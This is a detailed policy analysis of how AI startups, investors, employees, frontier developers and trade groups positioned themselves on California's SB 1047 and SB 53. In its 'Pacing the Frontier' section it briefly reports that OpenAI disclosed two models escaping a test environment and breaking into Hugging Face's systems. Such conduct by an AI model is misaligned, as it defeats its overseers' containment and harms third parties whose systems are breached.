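### Imbue and Magic

The campaign page *Support for SB 1047* quotes a letter from Imbue, a startup that develops its own AI models. Imbue described itself as one of the few companies that might in future train a model covered by the bill, but still thought the bill struck an "appropriate balance" between innovation and the risks of powerful AI.

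Imbue's endorsement is better evidence than Notion's that a startup could operate under the rules, because Imbue expected that they might one day apply to it. But its compliance costs were still hypothetical. Imbue also claimed to be "proof" that all frontier developers could adopt robust safety practices and remain competitive. Because it had yet to train a covered model, it could show at most that a smaller developer could afford such practices.

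The evidence for Magic, which builds AI for writing software, is thinner. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The release lists Magic with Imbue and Notion among "various start-ups developing or using AI" that had supported the bill, but gives no reason for Magic's support. Magic may have had similar reasons to Imbue, since both companies develop AI, but the release doesn't confirm this.

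The word "various" implies that there were other startups too. Even so, only three companies are named, while The Markup counted more than 130 founders on Y Combinator's letter. These numbers do not measure founders' opinions very well. Y Combinator could email thousands of founders whose companies it had funded, and signing took a minute. A company that wanted to support SB 1047 had to write its own letter while some of Silicon Valley's most powerful investors were campaigning against the bill. The true ratio of opponents to supporters was probably less lopsided, but there is no good reason to think that most founders secretly favoured the bill.

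### Musk and Buterin

Musk announced his support for SB 1047 on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, but concluded that California "should probably pass" the bill, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. Hetzner expected the bill to affect Musk personally because he had founded the AI company xAI the year before, and it had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

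Musk justified his support by writing that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk", as quoted in Business Insider's *Why California's AI safety bill is driving a wedge through Silicon Valley* (2024). His post did not discuss thresholds, audits or liability. This general principle would justify almost any law on AI safety, so it does not explain why he thought SB 1047 was good enough or what made the decision difficult.

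Musk had publicly insulted Wiener in the past, so he was certainly not backing the bill as a favour to him. His long rivalry with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a more plausible ulterior motive. Still, Musk was the only head of a company training frontier models to say publicly that the bill should "probably" pass. Anthropic, the other developer to comment favourably, wrote only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs".

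Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain platform. According to the sponsors' release, he praised SB 1047, but the release does not quote him or give his reasons. It also mentions him and Musk separately from the coalition's members, which suggests that neither had formally endorsed the bill. Buterin had no frontier AI company for the bill to regulate, so his support is harder to explain by business interests than Musk's.

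### Were there any venture capitalists?

The sponsors' list of supporters names Hollywood artists, the Iron Workers union and the National Organization for Women, but no venture capital firm. The list ends with "and more", so it is incomplete, though the sponsors would hardly have left out a well-known fund, which would have been their best answer to Andreessen Horowitz's opposition. If any venture firms supported SB 1047, they were too few or too quiet to matter in the debate.

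NVCA, which opposed the bill, told Newsom that it represented "hundreds" of venture firms and the companies they had invested in. Its members may not all have agreed, and some investors may have privately liked the bill but kept quiet to avoid annoying founders they hoped to fund. But no comparable group of investors told the governor anything different.

This is a little surprising given how NVCA describes its industry. Its letter says that venture partnerships generally last ten to fifteen years, longer than investors hold any other asset class. An investor with that time horizon should care about Notion's argument, since an AI disaster in year five would hurt every AI company in the portfolio. An investor who accepted the argument might still have thought that SB 1047 would do little to prevent the disaster, or that its immediate costs were larger. Investors who thought the disaster very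 unlikely would not have needed either reason.

### The employees' letter of September 2024

On 9 September, the day Newsom received the bill, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking him to sign it. The signers believed that "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place, and called SB 1047 "a meaningful step forward".

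Their most useful contribution was probably to say that it was "feasible" for developers to at least test for severe harms. Opponents had said that developers could not know in advance what a model might do, but these supporters had worked at the companies concerned, some of them on this problem. Whether the state should penalise a company whose tests or safeguards fall short is a separate policy question, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

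Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers, and Axios around 120. By the end of the month the sponsors were claiming more than 120, so people probably kept signing. The best-known included:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google;
- Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic;
- Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people;
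- Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI;
- Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and become public critics of it.

Olah, who was both a founder and an employee, went further in supporting the bill than his company did. Keele's signature is notable because a company's head of legal would normally have to deal with a law like this one.

The San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Tech.co, identified 37 of the 113 signers as current employees of companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others had left their companies or worked for ones that had not opposed the bill. Neither Tech.co nor Axios divides the whole list into current and former staff, but with Olah and Keele included, at least 39 signers were current employees.

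Thirty-seven people is a tiny share of the workforce. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had well over a thousand employees by then, so the signers made up less than 2 per cent of either. Meta had tens of thousands, although most of them had nothing to do with frontier models. The letter was not a staff revolt, despite Tech.co's headline. It shows that the bill had informed support inside the companies that opposed it, but not how common that support was, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never read the bill.

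The signers were also unrepresentative of their companies. Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo had all worked on safety or governance, and people who choose such jobs are more likely than their colleagues to think the risks are serious. Their views deserve weight because they also know more about those risks, but employees in other departments, such as sales, might have taken a different view.

### What a signature could cost

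An OpenAI researcher who signed the letter to Newsom was publicly disagreeing with an employer, while a founder who signed Y Combinator's letter was agreeing with an investor. OpenAI also did not have a good record with critics. According to Tech.co, it had made departing employees sign lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned, and it dropped this requirement only after a public outcry. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up his equity, according to Hetzner.

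In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google, including Kokotajlo, had complained about this problem in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that companies had little obligation to tell governments what they knew about the dangers of their models, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from disclosing it themselves. Two weeks later, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a statement from the same group.

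The legal risk of signing the September letter was probably small. The letter revealed no secrets, and the published passages did not criticise any company by name. The practical risks were greater for someone who still worked at a lab, because a manager can hold back a promotion or move an employee off an interesting project without mentioning the letter. SB 1047's whistleblower rules would not have helped much, since they did not cover campaigning for a bill. Some signers avoided these risks by staying anonymous.

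Signing was also much riskier for some people than for others. Former employees could no longer lose their jobs, though some may still have held shares. Anthropic's staff were backing a bill their chief executive had cautiously praised. The 37 took the greatest risk, so their signatures are more informative than the total number of signers.

Fewer current employees may have signed the letter because people with these views had already left. Kokotajlo told Hetzner in August that nearly half of OpenAI's AI governance staff had decided to leave and were "individually giving up". If he was right, some of the staff most likely to support the bill signed the letter as former employees or did not sign it.

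### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the same companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers, ten times the number Tech.co had counted in 2024. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the number of signers from each employer.

| Employer | Current staff who signed in 2024 | Signers at launch in 2026 |
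|---|---|---|
| Google | 19, all at Google DeepMind | 191 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 330 |
| Meta | 3 | 62 |
| Anthropic | No full count | 533 |
| Whole letter | 113, including former staff | 1,134 |

The number of signers at the three companies that had opposed SB 1047 rose from 37 to 583. The companies had also grown, so the share of employees who signed rose by a smaller factor.

The 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier," instead called on the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing down AI development if necessary. The signers were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter placed no requirements on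 anyone, whereas SB 1047 would have subjected the signers' own employers to testing, audits and possible fines within a couple of years.

The letter was also much safer for employees to sign, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it too. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, chose to remain anonymous.

OpenAI had also just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Nolan reported widespread alarm inside the labs. The number of signers passed 1,200 within a day.

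The tenfold increase is good evidence that more employees were willing to express concern about frontier AI in public, but support for a law like SB 1047 may have grown much less. Many opponents of the bill had said that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and they could sign the 2026 letter without changing their minds. Olah and Leike signed both letters, but the 2026 signatories also include Dean W. Ball, who had argued against SB 1047 as a policy analyst in 2024 and worked for OpenAI by the time he signed.

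## Why did Anthropic give qualified backing while OpenAI, Google and Meta objected?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the few companies likely to train a model above SB 1047's thresholds. Anthropic asked for many changes, got roughly half of what it wanted, and told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI wanted the federal government, not California, to regulate frontier models. Google and Meta thought the bill would hold back AI development. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published the weights of its Llama models.

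### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" and promised its support only if lawmakers made all the changes it proposed. If they made only some of them, it "may or may not" support the amended bill.

Anthropic's main complaint was about "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over inadequate safety measures before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked. It had spent months writing its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It expected a new state agency with no experience building frontier models to make worse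 mistakes and then enforce them.

Anthropic proposed letting companies write their own safety plans and holding them liable if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. If a developer had published and followed a plan that ignored biological weapons, the state could not have intervened unless the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But if terrorists had later used the model to make a pathogen, the gap in the plan would have counted against the developer in court, and the developer could have shared liability with the terrorists.

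Anthropic's position was very different from Midha's "zero liability at the model layer". Anthropic accepted that a laptop manufacturer should not be responsible for an attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent one. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. The argument is stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones, because users who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

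The letter listed six major changes and nine smaller ones. The table compares them with the amendments Calvin summarised and with the final text. It omits two drafting points about outside testing and military uses.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duties to publish and follow a plan and to be honest about it, and act on imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: the largest fines required harm or imminent danger, but courts could still order a company to comply with any part of the bill |
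| Count the quality of the safety plan when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Partly adopted: the division went, but the agency could also lower the computing threshold and set binding rules for auditors |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
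| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Refused |
| Demand less exact and repeatable descriptions of tests | Partly adopted: details due before release, not before training |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Remove the catch-all category from "critical harm" | Refused |
| Publish redacted safety plans instead of filing them with the division | Adopted |
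| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted: contractors could use the developer's reporting process |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever is higher | Partly adopted: $10 million only |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Partly adopted: the bill no longer mentioned deletion |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, not 72 hours | Refused |

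Wiener adopted four of these fourteen requests in full, six in part and four not at all. The 10 per cent rule would have mattered to a company like Startup B, which spent $12 million modifying a model that had cost $150 million to train. Under Anthropic's wording, Startup B would have had to spend at least $15 million to count as a developer, so it would have stayed below the threshold even if computing power became much cheaper.

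### The letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei described the amended text as "halfway" between the original bill and the one his company had proposed.

He thought the clearest benefit was that companies would have to adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it. Some developers had no plan, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about their test results. The bill would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, giving companies a reason to write a good one and to spend money finding out which safeguards work.

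Amodei's doubts were mostly about how officials would use their powers. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. He thought the wording allowed the agency to turn that flexible standard into a detailed checklist, though he didn't expect it to. He also worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and complained that lawmakers had kept the cloud customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. He wrote that these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state used good judgement.

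Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, posted Anthropic's letter to the governor with the comment "This isn't an endorsement", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024). That was consistent with the company's July letter, which promised support only if Anthropic got everything on its list. But Anthropic wasn't neutral either, since it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) gave a roughly accurate description of this position as "cautious support".

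Amodei's sentence calling compliance "feasible" for "companies like ours" was probably the most useful one for Wiener, because opponents could no longer claim that every frontier developer considered the bill unworkable. Newsom could also have quoted Amodei's doubts in his veto message, but he objected mainly to sorting models by size and cost. Anthropic had accepted those thresholds because they put the burden on large developers and mostly exempted smaller ones.

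Zvi thought Amodei had undersold the amendments. By his count, Anthropic got three of its six major requests, most of two others and none of the sixth, the removal of cloud customer checks. Of its nine smaller requests, it got five in full and three in part. Weighting them all by importance, he put the total at 75 per cent or more. To reach his count, he must have treated the whistleblower request as at least mostly met, but Anthropic said that lawmakers had not addressed it. Anthropic was right about that, because the final bill still protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had not lied and had followed its plan. "Halfway" is fair if Anthropic cared most about ending enforcement before harm occurred, as its July letter suggests.

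### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Washington

On the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them.

Kwon's best argument was that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are national security matters, and that the people who understand them mostly work for federal agencies or the military. If states competed to hire the few who also understand AI, he argued, every agency would end up with too few of them. He added that decisions about open and closed models affect export controls and investment rules, which states do not control. He also predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but he supported this only with letters from members of Congress,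 including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi.

Amodei agreed that catastrophic risks might in theory be "best handled at the federal level". But he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act by then. He answered the point about expertise by saying that California could use guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was likely to publish. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about whether a state should act while Congress did not.

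Kwon's examples of federal progress were weak. He cited international declarations, voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI, and bills in Congress to support the AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education. As Zvi noted, nothing in those bills could replace SB 1047. The Markup had already reported that the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

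Wiener replied that he agreed "ideally Congress would handle this", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, but complained that OpenAI had not criticised what the bill did. He was largely right, since Kwon objected to giving state bodies powers over national security but did not say which of the duties on developers were too strict. Wiener also read Kwon's letter as acknowledging that the bill was implementable, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That reading was wishful, because Kwon never wrote that companies could implement the bill.

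Zvi asked whether OpenAI would support the same bill if Congress passed it. Kwon didn't address this in his letter, so it is hard to know whether he objected to the rules themselves or to a state making them. OpenAI had also backed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated images, video and audio. Kwon could defend this because he accepted state laws on deepfakes in his letter. But a California labelling rule would affect AI products across the country just as SB 1047 would, so OpenAI did not oppose every state law with national effects.

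Two former OpenAI employees also responded to the company publicly. According to Zvi, they pointed out that OpenAI had spoken of the need for regulation but was now opposing an actual regulation. OpenAI was not necessarily being hypocritical, since a company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, but that explanation is harder to believe because OpenAI proposed no changes.

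Nine days before Kwon's letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later signed the employees' letter to Newsom, gave a more concrete reason for distrust. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, breaking internal safety rules. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures," he said. If his account is accurate, it is a good reason not to rely on the voluntary commitments that Kwon cited. Kokotajlo also thought SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. That is less convincing, because no model in 2022 was large enough to trigger the bill's main duties and a small release in India posed no obvious risk of mass casualties.

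### Google and Meta

For months, Google and Meta let trade associations argue against the bill for them (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*, Politico). The two companies sent their own letters in June. Alice Friend, who led Google's policy work on AI and emerging technology, wrote that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation while doing little about known risks. The Markup quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* attributes a similar warning to Meta.

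In a letter on 25 June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, argued that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for harms they could not prevent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he also complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no established benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required.

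Anthropic agreed that the science was immature, but concluded that each company should choose and improve its own tests, with liability as the incentive to do this well. It also had practical experience, having applied its policy to two major product launches. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks, so the bill's requirement for a safety plan would not have been new to them. Anthropic's July letter did not name Meta among the companies that had adopted one.

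Meta also had more to lose from the rules on derivative models. By August 2024, people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. Mark Zuckerberg argued that open-weight models prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and that Meta had already benefited from outsiders' improvements to its open software tools (Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*). Getting the same benefits from Llama depends on letting outsiders modify it, and SB 1047 would have required Meta to take reasonable care over the modified versions.

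The Llama models that Meta released in July 2024 were too small for SB 1047 to cover. But training the largest took more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so a successor trained with little more than three times the computing power would have passed the bill's threshold. Meta might then have had to keep that model's weights private.

Sherman argued that this would hurt startups too, because less open-weight development could leave them with few models to choose from. Engine made the same argument. Wiener gave Meta his usual answer that the bill did not cover startups. The risk Sherman described was real, though raising it also served Meta's interests.

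The August amendments did not satisfy the trade associations. CCIA (2024), which represents technology companies, joined a coalition letter on 23 August that acknowledged the removal of the perjury penalty but called the remaining liability "untenable". Anthropic had centred its own proposal on liability, so no amendment could have satisfied both Anthropic and the associations.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or try to gain from it?

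Supporters of stricter rules blamed Anthropic for weakening SB 1047. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described the amended bill as having "a little less teeth" and attributed the changes to Anthropic's suggestions. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) also reported that Wiener had taken the company's advice. Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable" and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

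The letters largely support this criticism. Anthropic asked the state to give up most of its power to act before a disaster, and partly succeeded. It also asked for narrower whistleblower protections, which Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about in their own long letters, according to The Markup. An employee who thought a model was dangerous, but knew of no false statement or breach of the company's plan, would have lost the bill's protection.

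Zvi, who supported the bill and thanked Anthropic for its August letter, was still "baffled" by Anthropic's objection to pre-harm enforcement. If extremely dangerous models may be only a few years away, the state cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts. Anthropic's July letter also did not address the fact that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Anthropic had itself written that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

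But not every weakness in the final bill came from Anthropic. Anthropic's July proposal would have let the state act against a company that lied about its safety plan, even if nobody was in danger. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could seek a court order in such a case but not the large fines, although a false compliance statement could still break existing law. Anthropic also defended shared liability for downstream misuse, which the trade associations still opposed in August. Zvi thought many of the changes made over the bill's history were strict improvements, even though some of Anthropic's changes weakened the bill's protections.

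Some investors and other opponents suspected that Anthropic wanted the bill because it would hurt competitors. One opponent accused Anthropic of being behind the bill and called for a boycott of the company in a post that got more than 600,000 views. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's customers would notice "how decelerationist you are", meaning how eager it was to slow AI down. Neither remark is evidence about Anthropic's motives. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, made a more serious version of the argument, claiming that the bill would entrench the largest developers by giving special treatment to their existing models and to versions built on them.

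Anthropic had something to gain. It already had a safety policy, so the bill would have burdened it less than it burdened rivals that had to write one. It sold access to closed models and defended developers' liability for modified versions of their models, which would have been hardest on companies that published their weights. It also asked lawmakers to drop the identity checks on cloud customers. Dropping them would have spared Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, some trouble, but Anthropic's stated reason was that federal requirements already covered the checks.

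Most of Anthropic's other requests are hard to explain as attempts to keep out smaller firms. It wanted a higher fine-tuning threshold and an agency that could raise the limits for covered models but not lower them. It also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, partly because a powerful new regulator might harm startups and independent developers. A company that wanted the law to keep out small competitors would also have had little reason to withhold support from the stricter July bill. The request to drop the uniform pricing requirement is more ambiguous. It would have left large developers free to charge customers different prices, but startups had complained about the requirement too.

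Anthropic said its July requests were meant to save the useful part of the bill. It thought provisions unrelated to catastrophic risk had caused much of the opposition, and hoped that removing them would win more supporters. In August Amodei added that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the idea of regulating these risks, and that the bill's backers had underrated this danger "until very late in the process". Zvi replied that the opposition came mainly from a campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and others who would have fought any bill. NVCA and the large trade associations still wanted the amended bill stopped, which mostly supports his view, though Anthropic could answer that lawmakers had adopted only part of its plan.

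Anthropic's description of SB 1047 also became harsher. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. That criticism fits the version Anthropic had refused to support in July 2024 much better than the one Newsom vetoed. Amodei had described the vetoed version's safety plans to Newsom as "flexible", with the details left to each company.

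## How did positions change for SB 53?

SB 53 met much less public opposition than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it outright. OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, registered no opposition to SB 53 and welcomed it once Newsom had signed it. Andreessen Horowitz still objected, but mainly because other states might copy California. Y Combinator and NVCA, which had campaigned hard in 2024, appear to have taken no public position. Only the trade associations opposed SB 53 much as they had opposed SB 1047, though more politely. Those who explained their positions mostly gave the same reasons as in 2024, which suggests that the shift came more from changes to the bill than from changes in their views.

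In July 2024 Wiener told Fortune that the fight over SB 1047 was like the "Jets vs Sharks", the rival gangs in West Side Story, and that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for input on the new bill. According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, most industry executives then stayed neutral. The title overstates Big Tech's support, since Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support.

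### Who registered a position

Organisations can register support, opposition or an "oppose unless amended" position with the committee hearing a California bill. The last is a promise to drop their opposition if lawmakers make named changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, lists the positions eight days after amendments greatly expanded the bill. The committee's 11 September analysis lists them just before the final votes.

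The July list has 40 entries in support, two in opposition (the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group) and four that opposed the bill unless amended. By September there were 56 in support and five in opposition, and the same four still opposed the bill unless amended. Formal opposition grew slightly over the summer even though Wiener was narrowing the bill.

Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear on neither list. Notion, Imbue and Magic, the three startups that had backed SB 1047, are also absent from both.

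A company missing from the lists may still have taken a position. Google and Meta let trade associations speak for them for months in 2024, and OpenAI lobbied Newsom directly in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

There is little other evidence of Y Combinator's view of SB 53. Its view can't be inferred from its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, because SB 53 had no perjury penalty, shutdown requirement or duty of care over other people's modifications, which had been among its main complaints. Y Combinator may have found the new bill tolerable, or hated it but expected to lose. A lobby group called the American Innovators Network criticised the law on behalf of "Little Tech", but that does not establish Y Combinator's own position.

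### Anthropic's endorsement

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. A year earlier, Amodei had told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits "likely" exceeded its costs but that he wasn't certain. This time the company simply encouraged California to pass the bill.

Anthropic had good reason to like SB 53, which included most of the changes it had requested and Wiener had refused outright in 2024. The bill doesn't require identity checks on cloud customers, has no catch-all category of harm, and gives companies 15 days to report incidents, except in emergencies. It only partly met Anthropic's request for narrower whistleblower protections. It protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have, but still protects them when they report a serious danger at a company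 that has broken no rule.

In 2024, Anthropic's main objection was that SB 1047 allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. That objection also applied much less to SB 53, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks.

However, SB 53 left out the other half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, liability for a disaster that a bad safety plan helped cause. The law, which Anthropic endorsed, relies instead on public disclosure and any existing liability.

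Anthropic's stated reason for supporting the bill was competition between developers. It argued that the bill would make existing practices at several labs compulsory, and that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. This is a sensible argument for disclosure rules even if every company means well, because an honest company that publishes bad test results loses customers to one that publishes nothing. The rules also required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of this material.

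In 2024, Anthropic had asked for less exacting descriptions of tests and for an agency that could only raise the thresholds. It now thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and regulators should be able to update the rules. Wiener had just moved the bill in the opposite direction with the September amendments, which removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature.

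Anthropic also influenced the bill before endorsing it. The committee's July analysis traces the original $100 million revenue threshold to a transparency proposal that Anthropic published that month. After the signing, Jack Clark said the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table" (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*).

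### OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI

OpenAI again argued for national rules. In a letter to Newsom, it warned that SB 53 would duplicate state, federal and international requirements, according to Industry Insider — California. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy work, said America had done best with "clear, nationwide rules" in railways, aviation and the internet (DeepLearning.AI, *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency*). Jason Kwon had made a similar argument about SB 1047, though he relied more on national security.

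Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that after the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". This was presumably a reference to the provision that lets companies satisfy the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal scheme. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* adds that OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as complying with state requirements because it had signed the European Union's voluntary AI code. A company that mainly objected to duplicate paperwork would make that request. The request fits less well with Kwon's claim that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, since it involves state requirements and a European code.

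Meta changed its tone the most. In 2024 it wrote that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California at a time where we should be promoting it" (quoted in Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024). But it called SB 53 "a positive step" towards "balanced AI regulation". SB 53 dropped the SB 1047 duty that threatened Meta most, which was to take reasonable care over modified versions of its open-weight models.

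OpenAI and Meta praised SB 53 after Newsom had signed it, when opposition could no longer stop it. Tech Policy Press notes that neither company had openly championed the bill, and that some large AI companies belonged to associations that were asking Newsom to veto it. At most, the two companies moved from opposing SB 1047 to accepting SB 53.

Google and xAI seem to have said nothing in public about SB 53. Musk had personally supported SB 1047, but that is weak evidence of xAI's view of a different bill.

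### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly to oppose SB 53 unless amended, but their letters were much friendlier than the coalition letter CCIA had joined in August 2024. In July they said they "greatly appreciate[d]" SB 53's approach to transparency and liability compared with SB 1047's. In September they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements".

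Those improvements were substantial. Wiener granted, at least in large part, four of the associations' requests: to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections, limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, let companies use their existing model documentation as transparency reports, and excuse honest mistakes in public statements. He refused to add a 60-day period to correct violations before a fine, or a clear statement that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

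The associations' first objection in both letters was that the bill regulated developers by size. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's Working Group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer instead of the model. The associations, which represented the largest companies, were thus complaining that the bill was too lenient on small developers. Wiener could not have satisfied both them and the startup investors who had spent 2024 complaining that SB 1047 would crush small developers.

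The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the required planning impractical, and predicted that AI development would leave California. It also objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the July text used a threshold of 10^26 operations instead. The complaint was probably left over from an earlier draft or from SB 1047. NVCA had made a similar mistake in 2024.

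When the bill passed, both CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto it. Wiener's concessions had softened the letters, but CCIA still wanted the bill to fail. The August amendments to SB 1047 had roughly the same effect.

### The founders who praised the bill

Three technology entrepreneurs praised SB 53 in the September press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Steve Newman, who co-founded eight startups, including the one that became Google Docs, wanted the public to "have information about risks from this technology". Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of Elicit, which makes AI research software, said the bill would provide evidence for later policy decisions. Darius Emrani, chief executive of Scorecard, a platform for companies that build AI agents, had worked on self-driving cars and said transparency had made that industry safer.

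Emrani's analogy is the most useful of the three because it comes from someone who had worked under such rules as an engineer. But self-driving cars crash often enough for regulators to learn from the reports, while the catastrophes SB 53 covers will hopefully be very rare. Under SB 53, regulators would therefore have to learn mostly from near misses and test results.

Elicit and Scorecard also registered their support with the committee, as did a few other small companies and the Trevi Digital Assets Fund, which appears from its name to be an investor. SB 1047's sponsors had named no venture capital firm as a supporter. But neither Elicit nor Scorecard was a frontier developer, so like Notion in 2024, they were supporting duties that would fall on their suppliers rather than on themselves. Three quotations in a press release from the bill's author also don't show what founders in general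 thought. However, nobody seems to have organised a founders' letter against SB 53 like Y Combinator's in 2024.

### Andreessen Horowitz before and after the signing

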